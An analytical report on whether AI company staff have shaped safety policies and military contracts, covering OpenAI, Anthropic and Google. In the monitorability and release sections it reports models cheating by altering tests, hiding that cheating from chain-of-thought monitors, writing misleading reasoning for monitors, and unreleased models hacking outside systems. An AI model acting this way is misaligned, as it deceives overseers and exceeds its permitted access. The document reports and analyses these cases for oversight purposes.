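Looking only at adopted proposals could make cheap prototypes seem much more successful than they are. Suppose employees at one company build 200 cheap prototypes and make ten expensive proposals, and management adopts four of the prototypes and one of the expensive proposals. A journalist who interviewed only the employees whose ideas were adopted would conclude that cheap ideas do best, because they made up four of the five successes. But only 2% of the cheap ideas were adopted, compared with 10% of the expensive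 ones.

The refusals that people remember are also unusual. Shazeer, Tworek and Dario Amodei were senior researchers known for their work, and reporters wanted to know why they had left. A less famous employee whose request for chips fails will more often stay and work on something else, and outsiders probably never learn about the proposal.

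## When does a safety proposal from staff become company policy?

It is harder for staff to persuade management to adopt a safety proposal than a product idea, because a safety proposal usually takes time or money and brings in no revenue. AI companies have still adopted several, mostly when a senior executive already agreed and the first step took little time or money. Companies have found it harder to keep these policies than to adopt them. OpenAI and Anthropic each made a well-known safety commitment in 2023, and neither kept it in its original form.

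### Two promises from 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist and a board member, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that date.

The promise had a number and a deadline, but people could read it in different ways. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips. The team might expect to use 20,000 of them for all four years, but get the equivalent of 20,000 chips for one year, which is 5,000 at a time over the four years. On either reading, the team's share of the company's chips would shrink as OpenAI bought more. If the total grew to 400,000, 20,000 chips would be 5% of it.

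In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike, who resigned that month, wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI broke up the team less than a year after announcing it.

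The team had probably suffered when Sutskever, its sponsor, lost his board seat after Altman's return in November 2023. He had been on the board when OpenAI made the pledge. The team was also competing for chips with ChatGPT and the training of new models.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities. The policy came from Anthropic's leaders at least as much as from other staff, but it gave employees a written rule to cite if they thought the company was moving too fast.

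Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. It also said that governments had been slow to regulate, that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that no company could implement some of the strictest security measures alone. Instead, it promised to publish safety goals and regular Risk Reports.

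Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. A simpler objection is that a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would let a competitor get ahead. Careless rivals are a serious concern, but Anthropic already had plenty of competitors in 2023, so the same argument was just as good a reason not to make the promise in the first place.

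Anthropic can still choose to pause. But employees who want a pause must now persuade their managers that it is wise, whereas before they could point out that the company had promised one. The company could rewrite even that promise without their consent.

### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Many recent AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. Chain-of-thought monitorability is the extent to which people or software can use this text to detect what a model is about to do. For example, a model that cannot fix a faulty program may write that it will alter the tests so the program appears to work. A monitor that reads this can raise an alarm before the model does any damage.

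Companies can easily make a model's written reasoning useless as a safeguard without meaning to. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker reported that when they penalised a model for writing down its plans to cheat, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. This suggests that developers should not train a model to make its reasoning look good.

OpenAI had already stated that practice in September 2024, when it released o1, its first reasoning model. It said it could not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or please users, because it wanted to be able to read the model's unaltered reasoning. It hid the raw chain of thought from customers partly for that reason.

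In July 2025 about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, non-profits and universities published a position paper on monitoring AI models' reasoning. They asked developers to measure how well this reasoning could be monitored, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They warned that further training could make the reasoning less readable, and that models with new designs might do much of their reasoning in strings of numbers that people can't read.

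Such designs could tempt companies. A word carries much less information than the numbers inside a model, so a model that doesn't have to reason in words might reason faster or better. A company that gave up this advantage would want to know that its rivals had done the same.

The idea had powerful supporters at OpenAI. Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, co-wrote the paper. The company also hired the two lead authors, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had begun the paper while working elsewhere. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Korbak investigated why monitorability had dropped in OpenAI's newest model family, Astra, while Balesni worked on commitments between companies to prevent further declines. They say Balesni discussed this work with board members and top executives and understood that senior people supported it.

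In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed both men and their colleague Jasmine Wang. The Information had by then reported on supposed new designs that would be harder to monitor. The three denied leaking the story and said it had harmed their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They asked OpenAI not to reduce monitorability further while it relied on monitoring for safety. They also quoted Pachocki's public statements that monitorability was "trending in a negative direction" and that he wanted to prevent a race into unmonitorable designs.

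OpenAI's chief scientist and the dismissed researchers wanted much the same thing. OpenAI had adopted the easier part of the proposal, leaving the chain of thought alone during training and studying it, and had done some of this before the position paper. The companies had not agreed to the more demanding part, a binding promise to give up a more capable design.

### From a word to a petition

Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of AI development so that safety work can keep up. According to Korbak and colleagues, Wang coined the term while helping to lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The term became widely known through *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition that employees of several AI companies published on 28 July 2026.

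The petition's signers warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to control them. They pointed out that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked Washington to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. They wanted the world to be able to slow down later if it had to. They were not calling for a pause or even a slowdown of then-current models, as Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* explains.

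*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the list of names, shows 1,134 signers on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. The programmer Willison counted 1,324 by 2 August. The 394 signers from OpenAI equalled about a tenth of the roughly 4,000 people the company employed in 2025. That is a large share for a public statement about safety, but far below the 97% of staff who had demanded Altman's return.

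Some of the signers were very senior, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, along with Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's Superintelligence Labs (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). Anthropic endorsed the petition on the day it came out. OpenAI was more guarded, saying that AI might "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

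Altman went further the next day, telling reporters in Washington that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow development, and that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The petition is hard to describe as staff pressing their bosses, because one chief executive signed it and another says his company helped word it.

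The companies also gave up very little by supporting the petition. It called for government action, so supporting it didn't require them to delay any products, and any limits that followed would presumably apply to competitors too.

### What did the petition cause?

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February–March | METR assesses internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI |
| June | Anthropic says the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development |
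| Week before the petition | OpenAI discloses that its models hacked Hugging Face |
| 28 July | Staff publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| August | OpenAI and Anthropic announce that they have paused some training or testing |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*; Anthropic and OpenAI promise embedded evaluators |
| 29 September | Both companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
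| 15 October | Anthropic announces that METR staff are working inside the company |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces pilot projects with four outside assessors |
| 22 November | Pachocki proposes common limits on training |

The details of the August pauses suggest that they were caused by the Hugging Face intrusion rather than the petition. The two are easy to confuse because OpenAI disclosed the intrusion just days before the petition. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some riskier kinds of training, after finding that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems.

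The companies would very probably have paused without the petition. Their pauses were short, were made by individual companies, and covered the kinds of training and testing that had gone wrong. The petition was about automated AI research and asked for tools that would let everyone slow down together. If the companies had been responding mainly to the petition, they would more likely have acted on those subjects.

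Amodei's essay is a closer match, since he adopted the petition's vocabulary and many of its concerns. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. He also argued that companies must slow down, while the petition asked only for the means to do so. But in June Anthropic had already called for an option to slow development, and the essay appeared four days after Coxon's resignation, when employees were urging executives to pause. The petition was one of several influences on Amodei, who already agreed with it.

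The petition may have had more effect on the staff themselves. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had become chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature in *Pacing the Frontier* that it would help establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. People who had kept quiet could now see hundreds of colleagues' names on a public list, which in Granovetter's model would have made it easier for them to act too.

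Several safety researchers spoke publicly under their own names in September. The Irish Times reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and that Julie Steele of OpenAI said companies needed to slow down. The newspaper connects these statements with Coxon, and they could have happened without the petition. Still, an easy public statement could plausibly lead researchers to speak out like this, even if it changed no company's policy.

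### Which evaluators got inside?

Embedded evaluators are outside safety assessors who have continuing, employee-like access to a company. Most earlier evaluators had a limited period to test a model. An embedded evaluator could also look at how the company trained the model, how the model behaved in everyday use and what staff thought of it.

Anthropic committed to this part of Amodei's plan without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. This was the easiest of the three steps for a company to take alone. The petition had not asked for it, and companies had already given METR some access. In February and March, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes. METR also investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, with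 Korbak as its technical contact at OpenAI.

In difficult negotiations, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared reports would reveal trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 14 October, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and be open about what they had withheld. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more flexible.

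Six METR employees now have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly challenge a redaction without disclosing what it covers.

The restriction on architecture matters for the monitorability dispute because evaluators who can't see a model's design would have more trouble telling whether a company was moving towards models that reason without words. They can still test how readable a finished model's reasoning is.

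METR has the best terms of Anthropic's outside evaluators. The non-profit SecureBio is reviewing the part of the company's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, and needs approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator and mentions early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research and Transluce test AI models for dangerous behaviour, while Goodfire studies what happens inside them.

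| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; only pre-approved employees may speak to them freely |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then a test of its monitoring | First phase covers that one run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
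| Goodfire | Finding problems during training by studying models' inner workings | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce's staff can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. They have some protection because OpenAI pays them nothing, they can publish what they asked for and whether they got it, and they will give the full, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.

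Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts its assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This makes access to staff a sensitive matter, because management would know that an employee with a concern that embarrasses it was speaking to an outsider. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

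Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained to the broadcaster that nobody had access to Slack, the employees' internal messaging system. Korbak, who had been dismissed by then, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expected to deepen these relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to more employees.

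OpenAI's pilots let credible outsiders examine unreleased models, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. But Altman had promised "employee-like" access, and an employee would find it hard to do the job if they could talk freely only to approved colleagues and read none of their messages. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but concludes that they do not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that included outside audits, and did not mention Altman's earlier and much stronger promise.

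By early December, Anthropic had largely carried out its promise with one evaluator, while OpenAI had begun a limited version with four. Political pressure helps explain why OpenAI acted. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that California sued the company the same week, claiming it had put growth ahead of safety. Staff influence is easier to see in the work that made embedding practical, such as Korbak's role in the Hugging Face investigation, than in the decision to promise it.

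### Should the newest models be released at all?

In late November the argument moved from how to check powerful models to whether companies should sell or even build them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who said both companies had internal models far more powerful than any they had released, and were struggling to make them safe enough for the public.

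Her sources described two dangers. During reinforcement learning, a model earns rewards for passing tests, and more capable models find more ways to earn them by cheating, which can include getting around their safety restrictions. The most advanced models had also sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version for the people monitoring them, so a reassuring chain of thought may be no evidence that a model is safe.

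The people she spoke to disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the problem. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another option under discussion was never to release the most powerful models outside the companies.

All of these accounts are anonymous, and employees have understandable reasons to hide their names. But Mills's sources included people inside and outside the companies, and she does not say how many were employees or how many favoured each option. Readers therefore can't tell whether two researchers or twenty demanded a stop to training, or whether those researchers had worked with the models they feared.

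Public statements support some of what they said. Korbak and colleagues also wrote, under their own names, that monitorability was getting worse, and OpenAI has said it expects more capable models to become better at recognising tests and harder to audit. The claim that many employees no longer believe the newest models can be safely released has much less support outside the article.

Anthropic's reply mainly addressed the idea of keeping models in-house. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. The Hugging Face intrusion supports the point about internal models, because unreleased models were responsible for it. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more time for security. Such a delay is a real sacrifice,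 but it doesn't show that staff caused it.

OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither company promised to stop training or to keep a particular model from the public. Several employees had also told Mills that executives were out of touch with how severe the risks were and might choose profit over safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that her article includes no direct response from executives to the accusation about profit. In response to the report, Democratic congressman Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly.

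### A limit that companies could share

Two days before that article, Pachocki had proposed a way to combine pacing with monitorability in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. AI companies would agree not to train models beyond a certain level until the companies reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring them. His example was a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors.

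He wanted to base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. During the first stage of training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers then test it on text it hasn't seen. If the test text has N tokens, and p(i) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came at position i, then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [log p(1) + log p(2) + … + log p(N)].

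A lower score means better predictions. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a more recent model about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. The more recent model also began to solve open problems in mathematics.

These improvements look small for such large changes in what the models could do. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability would be about 50%, but he does not know what they will be. He therefore proposes a limit that companies could apply before anyone knows which dangerous ability to test for. He also thinks that AI systems could find many improvements to this stage of training in quick succession, as soon as 2027, and that safety research is unlikely to keep up.

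He admits that the measure has weaknesses. It doesn't count advances made after the first stage of training, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable by teaching them to reason. Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, and small gains may mean more as models approach it.

Companies also can't compare their scores directly, because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two companies' models each have a total prediction error of 1,000 on the same passage. If the first company splits the passage into 1,250 tokens and the second into 1,600, their models score 0.80 and about 0.63. With a limit of 0.70, only the second company would have to stop, although its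 model is no better. Measuring the error per character would largely remove this problem, but the companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had used in training.

Unlike most staff ideas, the proposal came from the head of OpenAI's research, and Altman called it the most important thing the company had published in a while. OpenAI also gave up some secrecy by releasing figures that help its competitors see how far ahead it is. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought using it was much better than limiting computing power, since developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips.

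Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be, and OpenAI has not promised to keep to one on its own. On 23 November, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* found no comparable figures from other companies and questioned whether Anthropic, which had just listed its shares, would accept a shared limit.

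## Has staff protest changed which customers AI companies serve?

Staff protests have helped end some contracts, but companies have rarely adopted lasting rules in response. In 2018 Google gave up work for the Pentagon after thousands of employees complained, and it promised not to make AI for weapons. It withdrew the promise in 2025. A year later it opened its Gemini models to classified military work despite another staff protest.

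### Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 (The Washington Times, 2018). American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and the Defense Department wanted software that would turn the footage into what it called "actionable intelligence" (Global News). Google supplied image-recognition tools. People label objects such as vehicles in sample frames, and a model trained on those labels marks similar objects in new footage for an analyst to check.

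Google described this as "non-offensive" work. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'* reproduces a press report that the same technology could improve the targeting of drone strikes. Both descriptions were fair, because the software did not fire weapons but could help an analyst find a vehicle sooner and pass its position to someone planning an attack.

The news site Gizmodo revealed Google's role in Project Maven in March 2018 (Gray 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*). Employees then wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demanding that Google leave Maven and announce that it would never build "warfare technology" (CNAS's *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*). More than 3,100 people had signed the letter by 4 April. The total later passed 4,000, and about a dozen employees resigned (Digital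 Trends' *Google reportedly plans to end involvement with Project Maven*). The signers made up about 5% of Alphabet's workforce. More than 90 academics also published a letter against the project (Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*).

On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in 2019. Google kept working on the project until then, so the signers got most of what they wanted, but not immediate cancellation.

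Google would probably have stayed in Maven if staff had not protested. The first contract was worth only about $9 million, but in leaked internal emails, executives hoped it would grow to $250 million a year and help Google win bigger military customers. Greene reportedly told staff that Google would not take on Maven again because the backlash had been terrible for the company. Reporters and academics added to the embarrassment, but much of their writing was about the revolt inside Google. Maven is unusually good evidence that staff changed a decision, because Google had commercial reasons to stay.

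Google also had little revenue to lose. Even the larger contract, at $250 million a year, would have been less than 0.2% of Alphabet's revenue that year. If each departing engineer cost Google $5 million, losing 50 would have cost as much as that contract brought in annually.

A much smaller protest also succeeded temporarily. In early 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud business refused to build an "air gap", which physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Google needed this feature for secret government work, but management postponed it. Google later built air-gapped systems, and by 2024 the US government had cleared one for top-secret data.

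### The weapons pledge

Google answered the second demand on 7 June 2018 with a set of AI Principles. It promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. This promise was narrower than the ban on warfare technology that staff had asked for, because Google said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

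In October 2018 Google decided not to bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but it also lacked government certifications for part of the contract. The decision therefore doesn't show how much money Google would have given up for the pledge alone. In December 2022 Google became one of four companies sharing a successor contract worth up to $9 billion. The pledge, as written, did not rule out general cloud computing.

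Google removed the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that countries were competing to lead in AI and that democracies should be ahead. Google's rivals were already moving the same way. OpenAI, for instance, had dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024.

Google's pledge lasted six years and eight months. It may have had a real effect, since outsiders can't count the contracts Google declined. But Google abandoned it as military demand for advanced AI was growing, when keeping it would have meant turning down the most business.

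### Chinese search and Israeli contracts

Two months after the Maven decision, The Intercept revealed that Google was secretly building Dragonfly, a censored search app for China. A prototype linked people's searches to their phone numbers. About 1,400 employees signed a letter asking for more openness and an ethical review, and a few resigned. In November 2018, hundreds publicly called on Google to cancel the project.

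Google's privacy specialists may have done more damage to the Dragonfly project. They complained that its team had bypassed them, and the company reportedly then stopped the team from using search data it had been collecting through a Chinese website. In July 2019 a Google executive told the US Senate that the company had ended the project.

Employees probably hastened Dragonfly's end, and the leaks made the controversy possible, but Google might well have dropped the project without the petitions. Vice President Mike Pence, human rights groups and members of Congress from both parties had also demanded that Google stop, and Google did not have Beijing's permission to launch the app. There is no public sign that Google has revived the project.

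Protest against Project Nimbus failed. Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government under this $1.2 billion agreement from 2021, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Google has maintained that it did not intend the project for sensitive weapons or intelligence work. In April 2024, Google employees occupied offices in New York and California, including the office of the head of Google's cloud business. Police arrested nine people, and Google dismissed 28 employees the next day. The organisers put the total number of dismissals at about 50.

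Google kept the Nimbus contract. Leaving would have been harder than leaving Maven, where the contract was about to expire and Google only had to decline a new one. When Israeli officials awarded Nimbus, they said its terms barred the suppliers from cutting off service because of a boycott. To leave, Google would have had to break a long agreement with a government at war, and it would probably have faced a lawsuit and a political fight in Washington.

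Microsoft went further with an Israeli customer in 2025. In August, The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. Seven weeks after the report, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the outlets' reporting, and that the company had cut off some storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft continued its other work for the ministry.

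Employees had been protesting for more than a year by then, but in May Microsoft had said its reviews found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. In August, some employees occupied Smith's office. The press report was new, and it gave Microsoft a legal reason to act, because the company's terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians and much of the data was in Europe, where privacy law is strict. Some shareholders were also asking questions.

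The journalists had relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and sources at the company, so staff may have influenced this decision more by supplying evidence than by occupying an office.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and Claude became the first advanced model on the military's classified networks. The company allowed most military uses but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful purposes". An official told Axios that the two exclusions had large grey areas and that negotiating each use separately would be unworkable (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

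On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept, according to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic Pentagon breakdown*. Dario Amodei refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk, a category officials normally use for businesses tied to foreign adversaries.

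Anthropic sued twice because Hegseth had acted under two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked that court to reconsider (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). As of 20 November, Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

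Anthropic says the blacklisting that followed its refusal has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The company has reason to stress the damage in court, and Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic says the Pentagon’s supply chain risk label will have less business* that Amodei had said in March that the label affected only work on Pentagon contracts. Even so, Anthropic kept its two exclusions after they became costly, whereas Google had not kept its weapons pledge.

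It is much less clear that staff caused this. Curi writes that researchers complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a settlement, but she gives no example. In February one unnamed source told Axios that Amodei had to deal with unease among engineers about working with the Pentagon. Defence officials believed he was appealing to employees upset about the military's use of Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and to engineers at rival companies who might feel the same (Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026)). But those officials were furious with him and were guessing at his motives.

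Amodei had his own reasons to refuse. He argued that AI was too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with the technology. Staff may have had more influence on whether he kept refusing, because he had publicly refused on grounds of conscience and giving in later would have angered many of the researchers who had supported him. This is a plausible reading of Curi's claim, but there is no public account of staff blocking a particular offer.

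### What did rival companies' employees achieve?

The Pentagon was negotiating with OpenAI and Google at the same time. Staff at both companies published a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking them to hold to Anthropic's limits. The letter had more than 200 signatures on 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later reported almost 1,000. More than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean (The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic style red lines*).

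OpenAI signed with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's refusal. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, resigned, saying that surveillance and lethal autonomy deserved more deliberation. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, supported Anthropic's lawsuits in a court filing (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*).

OpenAI kept the Pentagon as a customer but revised the deal. Altman apologised for being "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. An analysis from the University of Oxford lists the reported safeguards, which include limits on mass domestic surveillance, a ban on directing fully autonomous weapons, and security-cleared OpenAI engineers inside the Pentagon. Staff can claim some credit for the revision, but customers were also boycotting ChatGPT, and OpenAI has published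 only part of the contract.

In April, close to 600 Google employees signed a letter against classified military work, and the number later reached about 1,000 (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Google signed its contract with the military anyway and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. The contract states that the military should not use the models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI thought that OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, contained at least some guarantee on surveillance.

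Perhaps OpenAI got firmer terms because its deal attracted more protest. A DeepMind researcher complained that many colleagues had never heard of Google's contract because management had not clearly announced it.

Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, spent two months trying to prevent the agreement. He later wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign, and he left in June (Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*). *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director resigned over the contracts the same month. The researcher Andreas Kirsch and the engineer Sofia Liguori followed in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) stresses that Liguori objected to current military work rather than to a speculative AI apocalypse. DeepMind staff in Britain had voted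 in May to unionise, partly over the same issue.

Google has kept the contract. It responded to the October resignations by saying that it reviews all such agreements against its policies and has safe channels for employees to raise concerns (Financial Express, *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*).

The thousand people who signed the 2026 letter were about 0.5% of Alphabet's workforce, compared with 5% for the Maven letter in 2018. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff, and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists people once used to organise. Google had also risked losing a contract in 2018, but by 2026, as management had just seen with Anthropic, a company that refused the Pentagon's terms risked a government blacklist.

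### Why a contract is easier to stop than a rule is to keep

| Decision | What staff wanted | Other pressures on the company | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Maven | Cancel it | Press and academics against; future military sales in favour | Let the contract expire |
| Google, weapons pledge | No warfare technology, ever | Military demand and rivals' sales | Adopted a narrower rule in 2018, dropped it in 2025 |
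| Google, Dragonfly | Review it, then cancel | US politicians; no Chinese approval | Ended it |
| Google, Nimbus | Leave | A long contract with terms against boycotts | Stayed |
| Microsoft, Unit 8200 | End all Israeli military work | Press evidence; its own terms; European law | Cut some services to one unit |
| Anthropic, Pentagon | Probably the same limits as management | Threat of blacklisting | Refused, and was still in court in November 2026 |
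| OpenAI, Pentagon | Keep Anthropic's limits | Customer boycott; a large government buyer | Signed, then revised terms |
| Google, classified work | Refuse it | Rivals had signed; risk of retaliation | Signed and kept the contract |

The Maven signers made a specific demand, so everyone could see whether Google met it. By contrast, managers have to interpret a rule for each new customer. Google's pledge on weapons did not settle whether cloud storage for an army counted as weapons work, and managers decided that without a staff vote.

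A rule can also lose a company a sale every year, so management has to decide repeatedly whether to keep it, whereas it may never have to reconsider giving up a contract. If management has a 15% chance of dropping the rule each year, the rule has only about a one-in-three chance of lasting seven years.

Staff have the most power when a contract depends on particular people. The nine cloud engineers could delay the air gap by refusing to build it. Refusal has less effect with general-purpose models, because researchers finish most of the work before a military customer arrives. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan had improved models for years and only later learned that the Pentagon might use them. He could refuse to adapt Gemini for the military, but his earlier work would remain in the models.

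A company can drop a single contract more easily when there are other suppliers, because a customer that can go elsewhere has less reason to retaliate. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, took over Google's Maven work. But a company that follows a rule against such contracts repeatedly gives business to its competitors, and the protesters may achieve little beyond keeping their own employer out of the work. After Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon signed up seven other technology companies for its classified networks, according to IBTimes UK's *The Pentagon Signs 7 Tech Giants for Classified AI Deployment*.

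Maven may also make protest seem to work more often than it does. Emily Mazo, who studies tech workers' collective action at Columbia University, says that employees who protested over social issues in the 2010s mostly met retaliation or silence (Bansal (2026), in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*).

### Should employees have a say over military customers?

Many people think elected governments should decide how armed forces use AI. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected the researchers at Anthropic or Google. A senior Pentagon official told Gold that a vendor that restricts lawful uses inserts itself into the chain of command. Altman similarly said it is "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. The appeals court majority also worried that an overly restricted model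 might cause an operation to fail by shutting down partway through.

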